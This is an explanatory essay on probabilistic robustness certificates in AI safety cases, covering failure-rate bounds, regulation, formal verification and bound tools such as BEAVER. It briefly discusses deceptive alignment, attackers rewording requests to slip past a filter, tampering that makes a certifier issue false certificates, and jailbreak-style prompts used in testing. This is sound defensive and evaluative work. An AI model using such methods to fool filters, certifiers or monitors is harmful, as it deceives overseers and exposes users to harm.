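# Using Probabilistic Robustness Certificates in Safety Cases for AI Deployment

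## What safety cases and robustness guarantees are

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and since 2024 AI developers and government researchers have tried to adapt the method to the most capable AI models. A robustness certificate is a guarantee, proved or statistical, that a model's behaviour stays within limits over a stated set or distribution of inputs. The certificate is probabilistic if it bounds how often the system fails, if the method that produced it has a small probability of giving a false answer, or if both are true. A developer can cite such a certificate as evidence in a safety case if the guarantee is relevant to the claim the developer wants to make.

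### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim, for example that a system will not cause a certain kind of harm in a certain use. This claim is usually too broad to test directly, so the writer breaks it into sub-claims and argues that together they establish it. The writer then either breaks each sub-claim down further or supports it with evidence, such as a test result, a proof or a design record. The writer also sets out the context: who uses the system and for what, which safeguards surround it, and what the key words in the claims mean. A case for a model that customers reach through a monitored interface does not apply to the same model if anyone can download its weights.

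Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, sketch a case of this kind for a frontier AI system, meaning a general-purpose model at or beyond the level of today's most advanced ones. Their top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. They support it with arguments about a list of hazardous events and work through two of them: output that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each event, they claim that the developer controls the risk sufficiently, and they argue this separately for development, deployment and the period afterwards. Their evidence for the development stage of the weapons claim includes a measured drop in harmful output after the developer filtered the training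 data. Because the sketch is a template, it gives the size of the drop as "X%". The case also needs grounds for confidence that the list of hazardous events is complete, because evidence about the listed events cannot make up for a missing one.

The sketch uses Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety cases as boxes and arrows, with separate symbols for claims, lines of argument, context and evidence. The notation makes it easy to spot a missing step. Feakins and colleagues object that one published template places evidence beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

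People can make the same mistake with certificates. Suppose a developer proves that a filter's verdict on a harmful request stays the same when an attacker changes up to three characters, and cites the proof under the sub-claim "users cannot get past the filter". Even if the proof is correct, someone still has to argue that attackers won't change more than three characters, when they could rewrite the whole request.

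### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Britain's railways came under safety case regulations in 1994, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. Under this style of regulation, the authority sets a goal and the operator must argue that it has met it, but the authority doesn't prescribe how. Operators in these industries keep the case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

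Work on safety cases for frontier AI began in earnest in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk. It suggested safety cases as one way to do this. That year, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases a research agenda. Its researchers later published sketches and templates, including an argument that a model lacks the ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks.

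Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety assurance, think AI developers left out much of the method when they borrowed safety cases from safety-critical industries. Developers justify safety cases by their record in those industries, but that justification fails if developers don't also adopt the methods that earned the record. Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases come too late. In their reading, a typical one argues that a finished model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers do test engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but their confidence comes mostly from engineering decisions made throughout development to make harm less likely. A safety case put together at the end risks becoming "paper safety", the field's term for a document that confirms a decision already made.

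This criticism applies fairly strongly to robustness certificates, which normally describe a finished model and cannot show that the developer looked for the right hazards. The comparison with aircraft is limited, however, because engineers can predict an engine's behaviour from its design far better than developers can predict a neural network's behaviour from its training. AI developers therefore have to rely more on measurements of the finished product than aircraft engineers do.

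Six months after the critique, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed doing part of the work earlier, during training. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, it said, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

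卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what OpenAI wants in the meantime. The documentation should cover how training keeps the model aligned and how the developer contains and monitors it. A second staff member then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and a newly discovered problem that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these measures in place when it published them.

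The guidelines concern training, so they do not settle how to argue for a deployment, but one requirement shows where a statistical guarantee could fit. OpenAI asks for monitoring with high recall, meaning that the monitor catches a large share of the misbehaviour that occurs. Recall is a rate, so a reviewer could reasonably ask how high it is, over which cases, and how sure the developer is of the figure.

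At least one person, Jasmine Wang, went from leading a team at the British institute to co-leading a safety cases programme at OpenAI, which she rejoined in 2025. This account comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them.

### Robustness and robustness certificates

A system is robust if it goes on behaving acceptably when its inputs vary. The definition is empty until someone specifies which variations count and what "acceptably" means. For a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, the usual definition runs as follows. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an input, and *B*(*x*) the perturbation set, which contains the changed versions of *x* that matter. Then *f* is robust at *x* if

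*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* in *B*(*x*).

For images, *B*(*x*) is often the set of all images within some distance *r*, called the radius, of the original. For text, it might be every version of a sentence with up to two words replaced by synonyms. The choice should follow from the threat model, which states what an attacker or the environment may do to the inputs. The definition requires only that the answer stay the same, so a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign on every image in *B*(*x*) is robust at that input.

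The definition fits less well when a system answers open-ended requests and there is no obvious set of "nearby" requests. A developer can instead specify a distribution of requests and a judge, which is a rule, classifier or person that decides whether an output is a failure. The failure rate is the probability that the system fails on a request drawn from that distribution, and a certificate gives an upper limit for it.

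Evidence about robustness comes in three main kinds:

- **Formal proof** establishes, by mathematical reasoning about the model itself, that no input in a stated set causes a failure. It covers inputs that nobody has tried, but it becomes very expensive as models grow, and Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks.
- **A statistical bound** comes from running the system on a random sample of requests and working out how high the failure rate could plausibly be. The calculation needs no access to the model's internals, so it works for a model of any size, but it holds only for requests from the distribution that supplied the sample.
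- **Attack testing**, or red-teaming, is a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, while an unsuccessful search leaves open whether a more skilful attacker would have found one.

Feakins and colleagues point out that most of the analysis in frontier AI safety cases so far is qualitative. Robustness certificates can add numbers to that analysis, but the numbers are easy to misread.

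### Failure rate and confidence level

A statistical certificate usually contains two percentages, an upper bound on the failure rate and a confidence level. Suppose a team draws 300 requests at random, runs the system on them, and finds no failures. The team can report a failure rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence, because if the system failed on 1% of requests or more, the probability of 300 clean results would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

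The 1% is an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the 95% is the confidence level of the procedure that produced the bound. If many teams tested systems this way, at least 95% of them would get a true bound. The rest would report a bound that was too low and would be unable to tell from their data. A 95% confidence level therefore does not mean that the system works 95% of the time, or that 5% of requests fail.

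Without running another test, a team can claim more confidence by accepting a higher limit on the failure rate, or a lower limit by accepting less confidence. The same 300 clean results support a failure rate of at most about 1.5% with 99% confidence. This limit is higher because the team chose a higher confidence level; the system has not changed. A reader needs both percentages to tell how strong the evidence is.

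### Pointwise and marginal guarantees

A pointwise guarantee applies to one particular input. For example, a proof might show that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within radius *r* of one photograph, but it wouldn't establish the same for other photographs. A marginal guarantee applies to the average over many inputs, so it may not hold for a particular input or group.

The difference matters most when failures are concentrated in one type of request. Suppose a service receives 90% of its requests in English and 10% in Welsh, and fails on 0.5% of the English requests and 5.5% of the Welsh ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. A marginal guarantee of "at most 1%" is therefore true, even though the service fails eleven times as often for Welsh speakers as for English speakers. Attackers pose a harder problem, because someone who finds a single request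 that defeats the system can send it repeatedly, and a guarantee about the average over ordinary requests doesn't protect against that.

Developers often combine pointwise and marginal guarantees. They compute a pointwise certificate for each of many test inputs, then use the share that pass to estimate what share of future inputs would pass. This estimate is marginal, even though each certificate is pointwise.

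### Sound and complete methods

A certification method is sound if its guarantees are always true when its assumptions hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every input at which the model is robust.

Suppose a classifier scores each possible answer and picks the highest. Its margin is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the nearest rival, and the answer stays the same as long as the margin stays above zero. If the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set is 0.3, the classifier is robust at this input. Finding that exact minimum can take very long, so many methods compute a lower bound instead. A method that computes a bound of 0.1 can issue a certificate, while a cruder method that computes −0.2 cannot, even though its bound is also correct. Both methods are sound, but the second is incomplete because it fails to certify an input where the classifier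 is robust. A missing certificate from an incomplete method therefore does not prove that the model fails. Trying 10,000 random changes and declaring the classifier robust if none of them alters the answer would be unsound, because the sample could miss a harmful change.

A statistical guarantee includes a confidence level, so a statistical method is sound if the bounds it gives are true at least as often as that level states. A sound method can still return a vacuous bound, which is true but rules out nothing of interest, such as a failure rate of at most 100%.

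## Setting the claim and the tolerable failure rate

A claim in a safety case must be specific enough for a test result to refute it, so "the system is robust" is too vague. A testable claim names the system, the failure, the requests it covers, the people who send them and the period for which it holds. It also includes a tolerable failure rate, the highest rate at which the claim would still be true. Tests can show whether the system stays within that rate, but not whether the rate is low enough, which depends on how much harm people will accept in return for what the system does.

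### A claim that a test could refute

Suppose a company offers an assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions on a monitored website. A filter screens every request and blocks those that look dangerous. The assistant answers 1 million requests a day, and the company will tolerate one seriously harmful answer in 30 days. It could write its claim like this:

> In the 30 days after launch, this version of the assistant, behind this version of the filter, will give on average no more than one seriously harmful answer to the requests customers send through the website.

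The claim covers the model and the filter together, so the system has not failed if a dangerous request gets past the filter but the model refuses to answer it. If the company retrains the model or adjusts the filter, it has a new system, and someone has to argue that the old test results still apply.

The term "seriously harmful" is too vague to use until the company chooses who will judge the answers. Here, two trained reviewers use written criteria to decide whether an answer would give someone practical help in killing or seriously injuring people. The company should fix the criteria before it tests, because otherwise it could lower the failure rate by reclassifying a few awkward answers.

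"Customers" includes people who want harmful help and who reword a request after a refusal, since some customers will do that. It excludes attackers who find one request that works and send it repeatedly. The safety case needs a separate claim about these attackers, with its own evidence.

The 30-day period is partly a matter of convenience, but it also limits how long the company relies on customers' requests remaining similar to those in testing. After 30 days, the company has to renew the claim or withdraw it.

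### From one harmful answer a month to a failure rate

The assistant answers 30 million requests in 30 days, so one harmful answer in that period is a failure rate of 1 in 30 million, or about 3.3 in 100 million.

The company needs both the monthly count of harmful answers and the rate per request. Testers work with the rate because they test one request at a time, but the public is affected by the count. If traffic grew tenfold and the rate stayed the same, a claim that mentioned only the rate would still be true, even though the assistant would give ten harmful answers a month instead of one.

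The claim limits the average number of failures, so a given 30-day period can have more. If failures occur independently at exactly the tolerable rate, the chance of two or more in 30 days is about 26%. Keeping this chance below 5% would require a rate of roughly 1.2 failures in 100 million requests, about a third of the original figure. The company in this example accepts a limit on the average.

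A rate of 3.3 in 100 million is very hard to test directly, since almost every request in a random sample would be harmless. Suppose, though, that only 1 request in 10,000 is of the dangerous kind, meaning that a full and competent answer to it would be seriously harmful. The assistant then receives about 100 dangerous requests a day, or 3,000 in 30 days. If harmful answers come only from these, the filter may let through one in 3,000:

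(3.3 × 10⁻⁸) ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 3,000.

This assumes the model gives a harmful answer to every dangerous request that gets past the filter, which is cautious because the model will refuse some of them.

The company's target failure rate is now 10,000 times higher, so checking it takes far fewer tests. Testers can also concentrate on the requests the filter should block. Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because a filter that blocked nothing would classify 99.99% of requests correctly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) gives a similar example from medicine. The maker of a skin cancer app advertised 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

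In exchange for the easier target, the company has taken on new assumptions. Writing *p*₁ for the failure rate on dangerous requests and *p*₂ for the failure rate on all the others, the overall rate is

0.0001 × *p*₁ + 0.9999 × *p*₂,

and the calculation above set *p*₂ to zero. Suppose instead that the assistant gives a seriously harmful answer to 1 in 100 million ordinary requests. That adds 0.3 harmful answers in 30 days, which leaves 0.7 for the dangerous requests, and the filter may now fail on only about 1 in 4,300 of them. If *p*₂ were 1 in 30 million, ordinary requests would use up the whole allowance. Nobody can confirm such a small *p*₂ with a modest random sample, so the company needs another kind of argument, for example that an answer to a harmless question will not contain weapon-making instructions. That is fairly plausible for weapons. It would be much weaker if "seriously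 harmful" included bad medical advice, because an innocent question about doses can get a lethal answer.

The assumed share of dangerous requests could be wrong too. If it were 1 in 5,000, a filter that exactly met its target would let through two dangerous requests in 30 days. The company can estimate the share by having reviewers read a random sample of requests, but even 100,000 requests would contain only about ten dangerous ones. Before launch, the company has no customer requests to sample, so it would have to use a figure from a similar product or a trial.

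Finally, the dangerous requests in the test must resemble those that customers will send. A filter might stop nearly every blunt request for a bomb recipe but miss many that customers present as fiction. If the test set contains mostly blunt requests, the measured failure rate will be too low. Differences between groups of users can also make it too low.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage scheme

The company in the example chose its own tolerable failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that a public authority should choose it instead. They propose separating the value judgement from the measurement so that the developer being tested does not also decide what counts as passing.

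In Stage One, the authority sets and publishes the acceptable failure probability, *δ*, and the input domain, *ε*, which covers the variations in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise that the system must handle. Levy and Perl compare choosing *δ* to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society accepts in return for mobility. They want regulators and developers to settle *ε* together because it depends on the conditions the system will face.

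In Stage Two, the developer runs a statistical test called RoMA, or its extension gRoMA for whole categories of input, and obtains an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than *δ*. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so an outside body can repeat it and either confirm or defeat the certificate. The developer must recertify the system after a material update or a change in where it operates.

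Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They set *δ* at one in a billion per hour of operation and divide it among three hazards: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. They weight each hazard's failure probability by how often the car meets that hazard, and the weighted sum must not exceed *δ*. The assistant's two-part formula works the same way, with dangerous and ordinary requests in place of the hazards.

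The braking example also shows how easy it is to mix units in such a budget. The limit is per hour, but the test measures the probability that a disturbed image leads to a misclassification, and Levy and Perl compare the two directly. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If each image were a separate chance to fail, a failure rate of one in a billion per image would be about one in 9,000 per hour. A real brake would probably combine several images before acting, so its true rate could be lower, but someone still has to do the conversion and justify it.

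Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept. It contains no measured failure rate for a real brake, and they leave a trial on a deployed system to future work. They also acknowledge that an authority could define the input domain badly, and a certificate would then show compliance with a flawed measure. The test is also harder to apply to language models, because it relies on a statistical assumption that often fails when the disturbances are typing errors. Levy and Perl say their scheme leaves the governance of general-purpose models open, among other problems.

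### How far the comparison with aviation holds

The figure of one in a billion comes from aviation. Under ARP 4754, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, engineers work out how critical each function is and how often it may fail. For a safety-critical function such as flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours. Levy and Perl rightly take this as proof that a complex industry can work with explicit numerical targets.

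Carrying the number itself over to AI is harder. The assistant is allowed one failure in 30 days, or 720 hours of service, which is about 1.4 million times the aviation limit. But an aircraft's hours are hours of use. If a customer spends one minute on each request, 30 million requests add up to 500,000 hours of use, and one failure in that time is only 2,000 times the limit. Counting hours of use instead of hours of service changes the comparison by a factor of about 700, although the assistant is the same. The failures also differ, because losing flight control can kill everyone on board, whereas a harmful answer injures nobody unless the person who receives it acts on it and succeeds.

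Aviation also relies on much more than a final test. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer could confirm the limit by running one aircraft's software. DO-178, the industry's software standard, instead requires developers to document and trace their work throughout development, and conventional certification draws on code review and analysis of the program's structure. Levy and Perl replace this inspection with sampling because a neural network's learned weights are hard to inspect. Their reason is sound, but their approach is open to Feakins and colleagues' complaint about borrowing an older industry's standing without its methods.

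Levy and Perl repeat a 2011 statement that no commercial aircraft had crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. But in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software followed its specification, so the statement may still be literally true, but the specification was dangerous. A regulator who sets a strict limit for the wrong failure, or misjudges how serious a failure is, can make the same kind of mistake with AI.

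The analogy is weakest where people want the system to fail. RoMA treats disturbances as random, as aviation engineers treat component faults, and Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from its scope. That approach suits a camera with a dirty lens much better than the assistant's filter, because many of the people who send dangerous requests are trying to get past the filter.

### What the law requires

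Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page contains no figure for any of the three. Providers, the companies that develop the systems and put them on the market, must declare levels of accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare a level of robustness.

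Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to requiring a tolerable failure rate. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers therefore need a threshold before testing starts, but the law does not specify its value, and the paragraph on testing does not require them to publish it.

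These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including some in education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery, toys and lifts. A general assistant for customers would probably fall outside both groups unless the company offered it for a listed use.

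Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found in April 2026 that no adopted standard, guideline or court decision explained what level of accuracy is "appropriate". European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect will describe how to choose and document a measure but leave the acceptable level to providers.

The Act covers general-purpose models in separate provisions. Extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but this threshold does not limit how often a model may fail. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the provisions for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, developers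 set and justify their own criteria for accepting systemic risk. The code gives no maximum probability of failure.

California takes a similar approach in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be.

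The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten resulting gaps. The first is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and the third is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, though the report's summary proposes no figure. Twelve days after publication, the committee's chair wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that the Prime Minister had taken up many of the report's principles.

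### Whether regulators should set a number

The main argument for an official number is that, without one, companies decide how much risk other people bear. The company in the example decided that one seriously harmful answer a month was tolerable, but the people such an answer might help injure had no part in the decision. A competitor could choose ten a month and make an equally valid safety case. An official number would hold both companies to the same limit, and neither could relax it after disappointing results.

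Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds cannot work, because the right level depends on what the system is for. If a hospital replaces dermatologists' check-ups with a melanoma detector, the detector should outperform the dermatologists. If general practitioners use it as an extra check on patients who would otherwise see no specialist, a less accurate detector may be good enough. Even the standard "as good as a human" doesn't specify whether to compare the system with an average doctor or the best one.

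This is a strong objection to a single number for all AI systems, but Levy and Perl want a separate *δ* for each kind of deployment. A regulator could therefore set different limits for the two uses of the melanoma detector. But the regulator would need a great many numbers, each with its own definition of failure, and would have to revise them as systems and uses changed.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave people exposed to serious risks. Aviation's limit came from decades of expert deliberation, and Levy and Perl concede that many uses of AI have no accident record or existing consensus from which to derive a limit. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a flexible law that delegates technical details,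 including thresholds. Delegation would make a threshold easier to correct, but the body setting it would still have to justify its choice.

Regulators have little basis for choosing a threshold today. For now, they could do more good by requiring each company to publish its threshold, definition of failure and reasons before testing, and by having someone independent check the result. Others could then see what companies consider acceptable and challenge it. The company with the assistant would have to explain why it chose one harmful answer a month, perhaps by estimating how much the answer would add to what a determined person could already find elsewhere.

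## Formal verification: proofs about every input or every output

In formal verification, a proof about a neural network usually has this form:

for every *x* in the set *S*, the output *f*(*x*) has property *P*.

A proof about every input often covers a perturbation set, such as all images within a given radius of one photograph. With a language model, researchers can also fix one prompt and prove something about every answer the model might give. The first kind of proof works best for small networks, while the second has been done for models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but only for very short answers.

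### Exact solving

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that gives aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. Its prototype uses 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions. One might want to prove, for instance, that a network never advises "no conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

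*Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that could handle networks of this size, about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If it were known which neurons had positive sums, the network would reduce to linear equations, and standard methods could quickly find any input that broke the property. Since this isn't known in advance, the solver has to consider both cases for each neuron, and 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. To reduce the work, Reluplex splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to.

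Solvers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 186 ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

No known method is fast on every network, however, because the problem is NP-complete. A counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but a fast way of always finding one would also solve a large family of hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions with three variables each. A benchmark in the competition turns 3-SAT problems into networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network computes whether the conditions hold, and the other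 half detects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. An input that breaks the property then exists only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all such networks would solve 3-SAT quickly.

### Bound propagation

Most leading verifiers avoid much of this case-splitting by calculating limits on each neuron's value and passing them forward through the network. Suppose an input *x* can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and a tiny network computes

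*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), margin = 1.5 − *a* − *b*.

The classifier is robust if the margin stays above zero. The simplest method bounds *a* and *b* separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least −0.5, which is too low to prove robustness. The bound is loose because *x* cannot be positive and negative at once, so *a* and *b* cannot both be 1. A better method tracks how each neuron depends on *x*. Over this range, *a* is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2, so their sum is at most 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, and the classifier is robust.

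In a larger network, even these linear limits are often too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into parts, such as *x* below zero and *x* above zero, and calculates tighter limits for each. The tool α,β-CROWN works this way and won the 2026 competition.

These methods still struggle with fairly modest networks, and nobody can use them to verify the company's assistant. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It failed to settle 2,994 of them, including 14% of the problems from one classifier. The competition's benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models, uses models with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

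The company's filter is a better candidate. Many filters consist of a large model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small classifier that takes the embedding as input. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses small classifiers of this kind, with 128 hidden neurons. Its designers reword a sentence in many ways, compute the embeddings and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right verdict everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the large model, so a customer's rewording could produce an embedding outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

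Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported results from the tool that came fourth, and one from the winner. A safety case should therefore name the verifier and its version, and preferably include a second tool's check of the result. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

### Lipschitz certificates

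Another approach is to design the network so that its output cannot change quickly as the input changes. A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most *K* if moving the input by a distance *d* never changes the output by more than *K* × *d*. If a classifier's margin at some input is *m* and the margin has Lipschitz constant *K*, the classifier gives the same answer for every input less than *m*/*K* away. Once *K* is known, certifying an input takes one run of the network and a simple calculation.

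Keeping *K* small is difficult. The usual way to bound it is to multiply the layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, and a margin of 0.3 then certifies a radius of only about 0.0003. If every layer has a constant of 1, the bound is also 1, and the same margin certifies a radius of 0.3.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this second kind of network to between one and two billion parameters, building it mainly from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations and shifts. They trained a separate model for each of two radii and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With one billion parameters and a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, the model classified 55.9% of the images correctly, and 40.3% were both correct and certified. At a radius of 1, the figures were 40.2% and 21.1%. Doubling the parameters raised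 the certified shares to 41.2% and 22.4%. The earlier Lipschitz model in their comparison certified 14.2% at a radius of 1.

These certificates are deterministic, unlike those from randomized smoothing, which hold only with high probability. But a radius of 1 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour in one pixel from its minimum to its maximum uses up the whole radius. A change of the same size spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image would shift each value by less than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Fog or a sticker on a road sign would change an image far more. Classifiers with this guarantee are also less accurate than ordinary ones, which can classify about 90% of ImageNet images correctly.

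### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs assume the network computes with exact numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, 1,000,000 + 0.01 − 1,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 1,000,000.01. Subtracting first gives 0.01, so the order of operations also matters. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers therefore prove things about an idealised network rather than the one developers deploy.

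Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's robustness proofs. Lipschitz certificates are cautious, so they might leave enough room for rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this with three small image classifiers and a certifier whose own code had been formally verified. He found false certificates for all three, but only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none at the radii people normally use.

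Murray then tampered with the models by adding a huge constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly, so the certifier did not detect the tampering. In the real computation, they left large rounding errors. At the normal radii, he found 24, 204 and 370 false certificates among the three models' test images, although each model lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

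Rounding is therefore a small concern for a company that trained its own model in the ordinary way, but a serious one for a company certifying a model from someone it doesn't trust. Murray also devised a check that allows for rounding. On five of six models, the share of inputs it certified was only 0.2 to 6 percentage points lower than before. On the sixth, the share fell from 46% to 19%, though extra measurements before deployment raised it to 33%. With 16-bit numbers, the check certified no inputs.

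### Proofs about a language model's answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In principle, one could list every possible answer to a prompt and add up the probabilities of those a judge finds acceptable. There are far too many answers to list, but a few often account for most of the probability.

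*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, December 2025, revised November 2026) uses this fact to bound the probability that a model's answer is acceptable. It builds a tree of partial answers. At each step, it takes the most probable unfinished answer, runs the model once and adds every possible next token. When an answer is complete, the judge checks whether it is acceptable.

Suppose a model's answer to a dangerous request begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.74 and with "Sure" with probability 0.20. Hundreds of rarer openings share the remaining 0.06. Every answer that begins with "Sorry" is the same refusal. After "Sure", the model gives harmless general advice 80% of the time (an overall probability of 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16) and harmful instructions 20% of the time (0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04).

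| Answers judged so far | Acceptable | Violating | Unresolved | Range for the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Refusal | 0.74 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.74 to 1 |
| Harmless advice | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Harmful instructions | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 to 0.96 |

The search can stop here if each remaining opening is rare enough. The true value lies between 0.90, if all the unresolved answers are violations, and 0.96, if all are acceptable. This range contains no sampling error, so it needs no confidence level.

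The verdict depends on how high a probability of an acceptable answer the developer requires:

- If the developer requires 0.85, the prompt is **safe**, because even the lower limit of 0.90 is high enough.
- If the developer requires 0.97, the prompt is **risky**, because even the upper limit of 0.96 is too low.
- If the developer requires 0.93, the prompt is **open**, because the true value could be on either side.

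### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five downloadable models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tasks concerned leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. For each task they used 300 prompts, most with added instructions meant to make the model misbehave. They required an acceptable answer with probability 0.9. The table combines the five models, so each row covers 1,500 verdicts. The percentages are rounded.

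| Task | Longest answer | Safe | Risky | Open | Model runs per prompt | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | 43% | 51% | 6% | 19 | 3.5 seconds |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 14% | 39% | 46% | 1,139 | 133 seconds |
| Toxic language | 32 tokens | 15% | 65% | 21% | 538 | 123 seconds |

The times are for running 32 prompts at once on one high-end graphics processor, or two for the largest model. Results for toxic language varied widely between models. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, was risky on 18% of the prompts and Gemma-3-12B on 94%.

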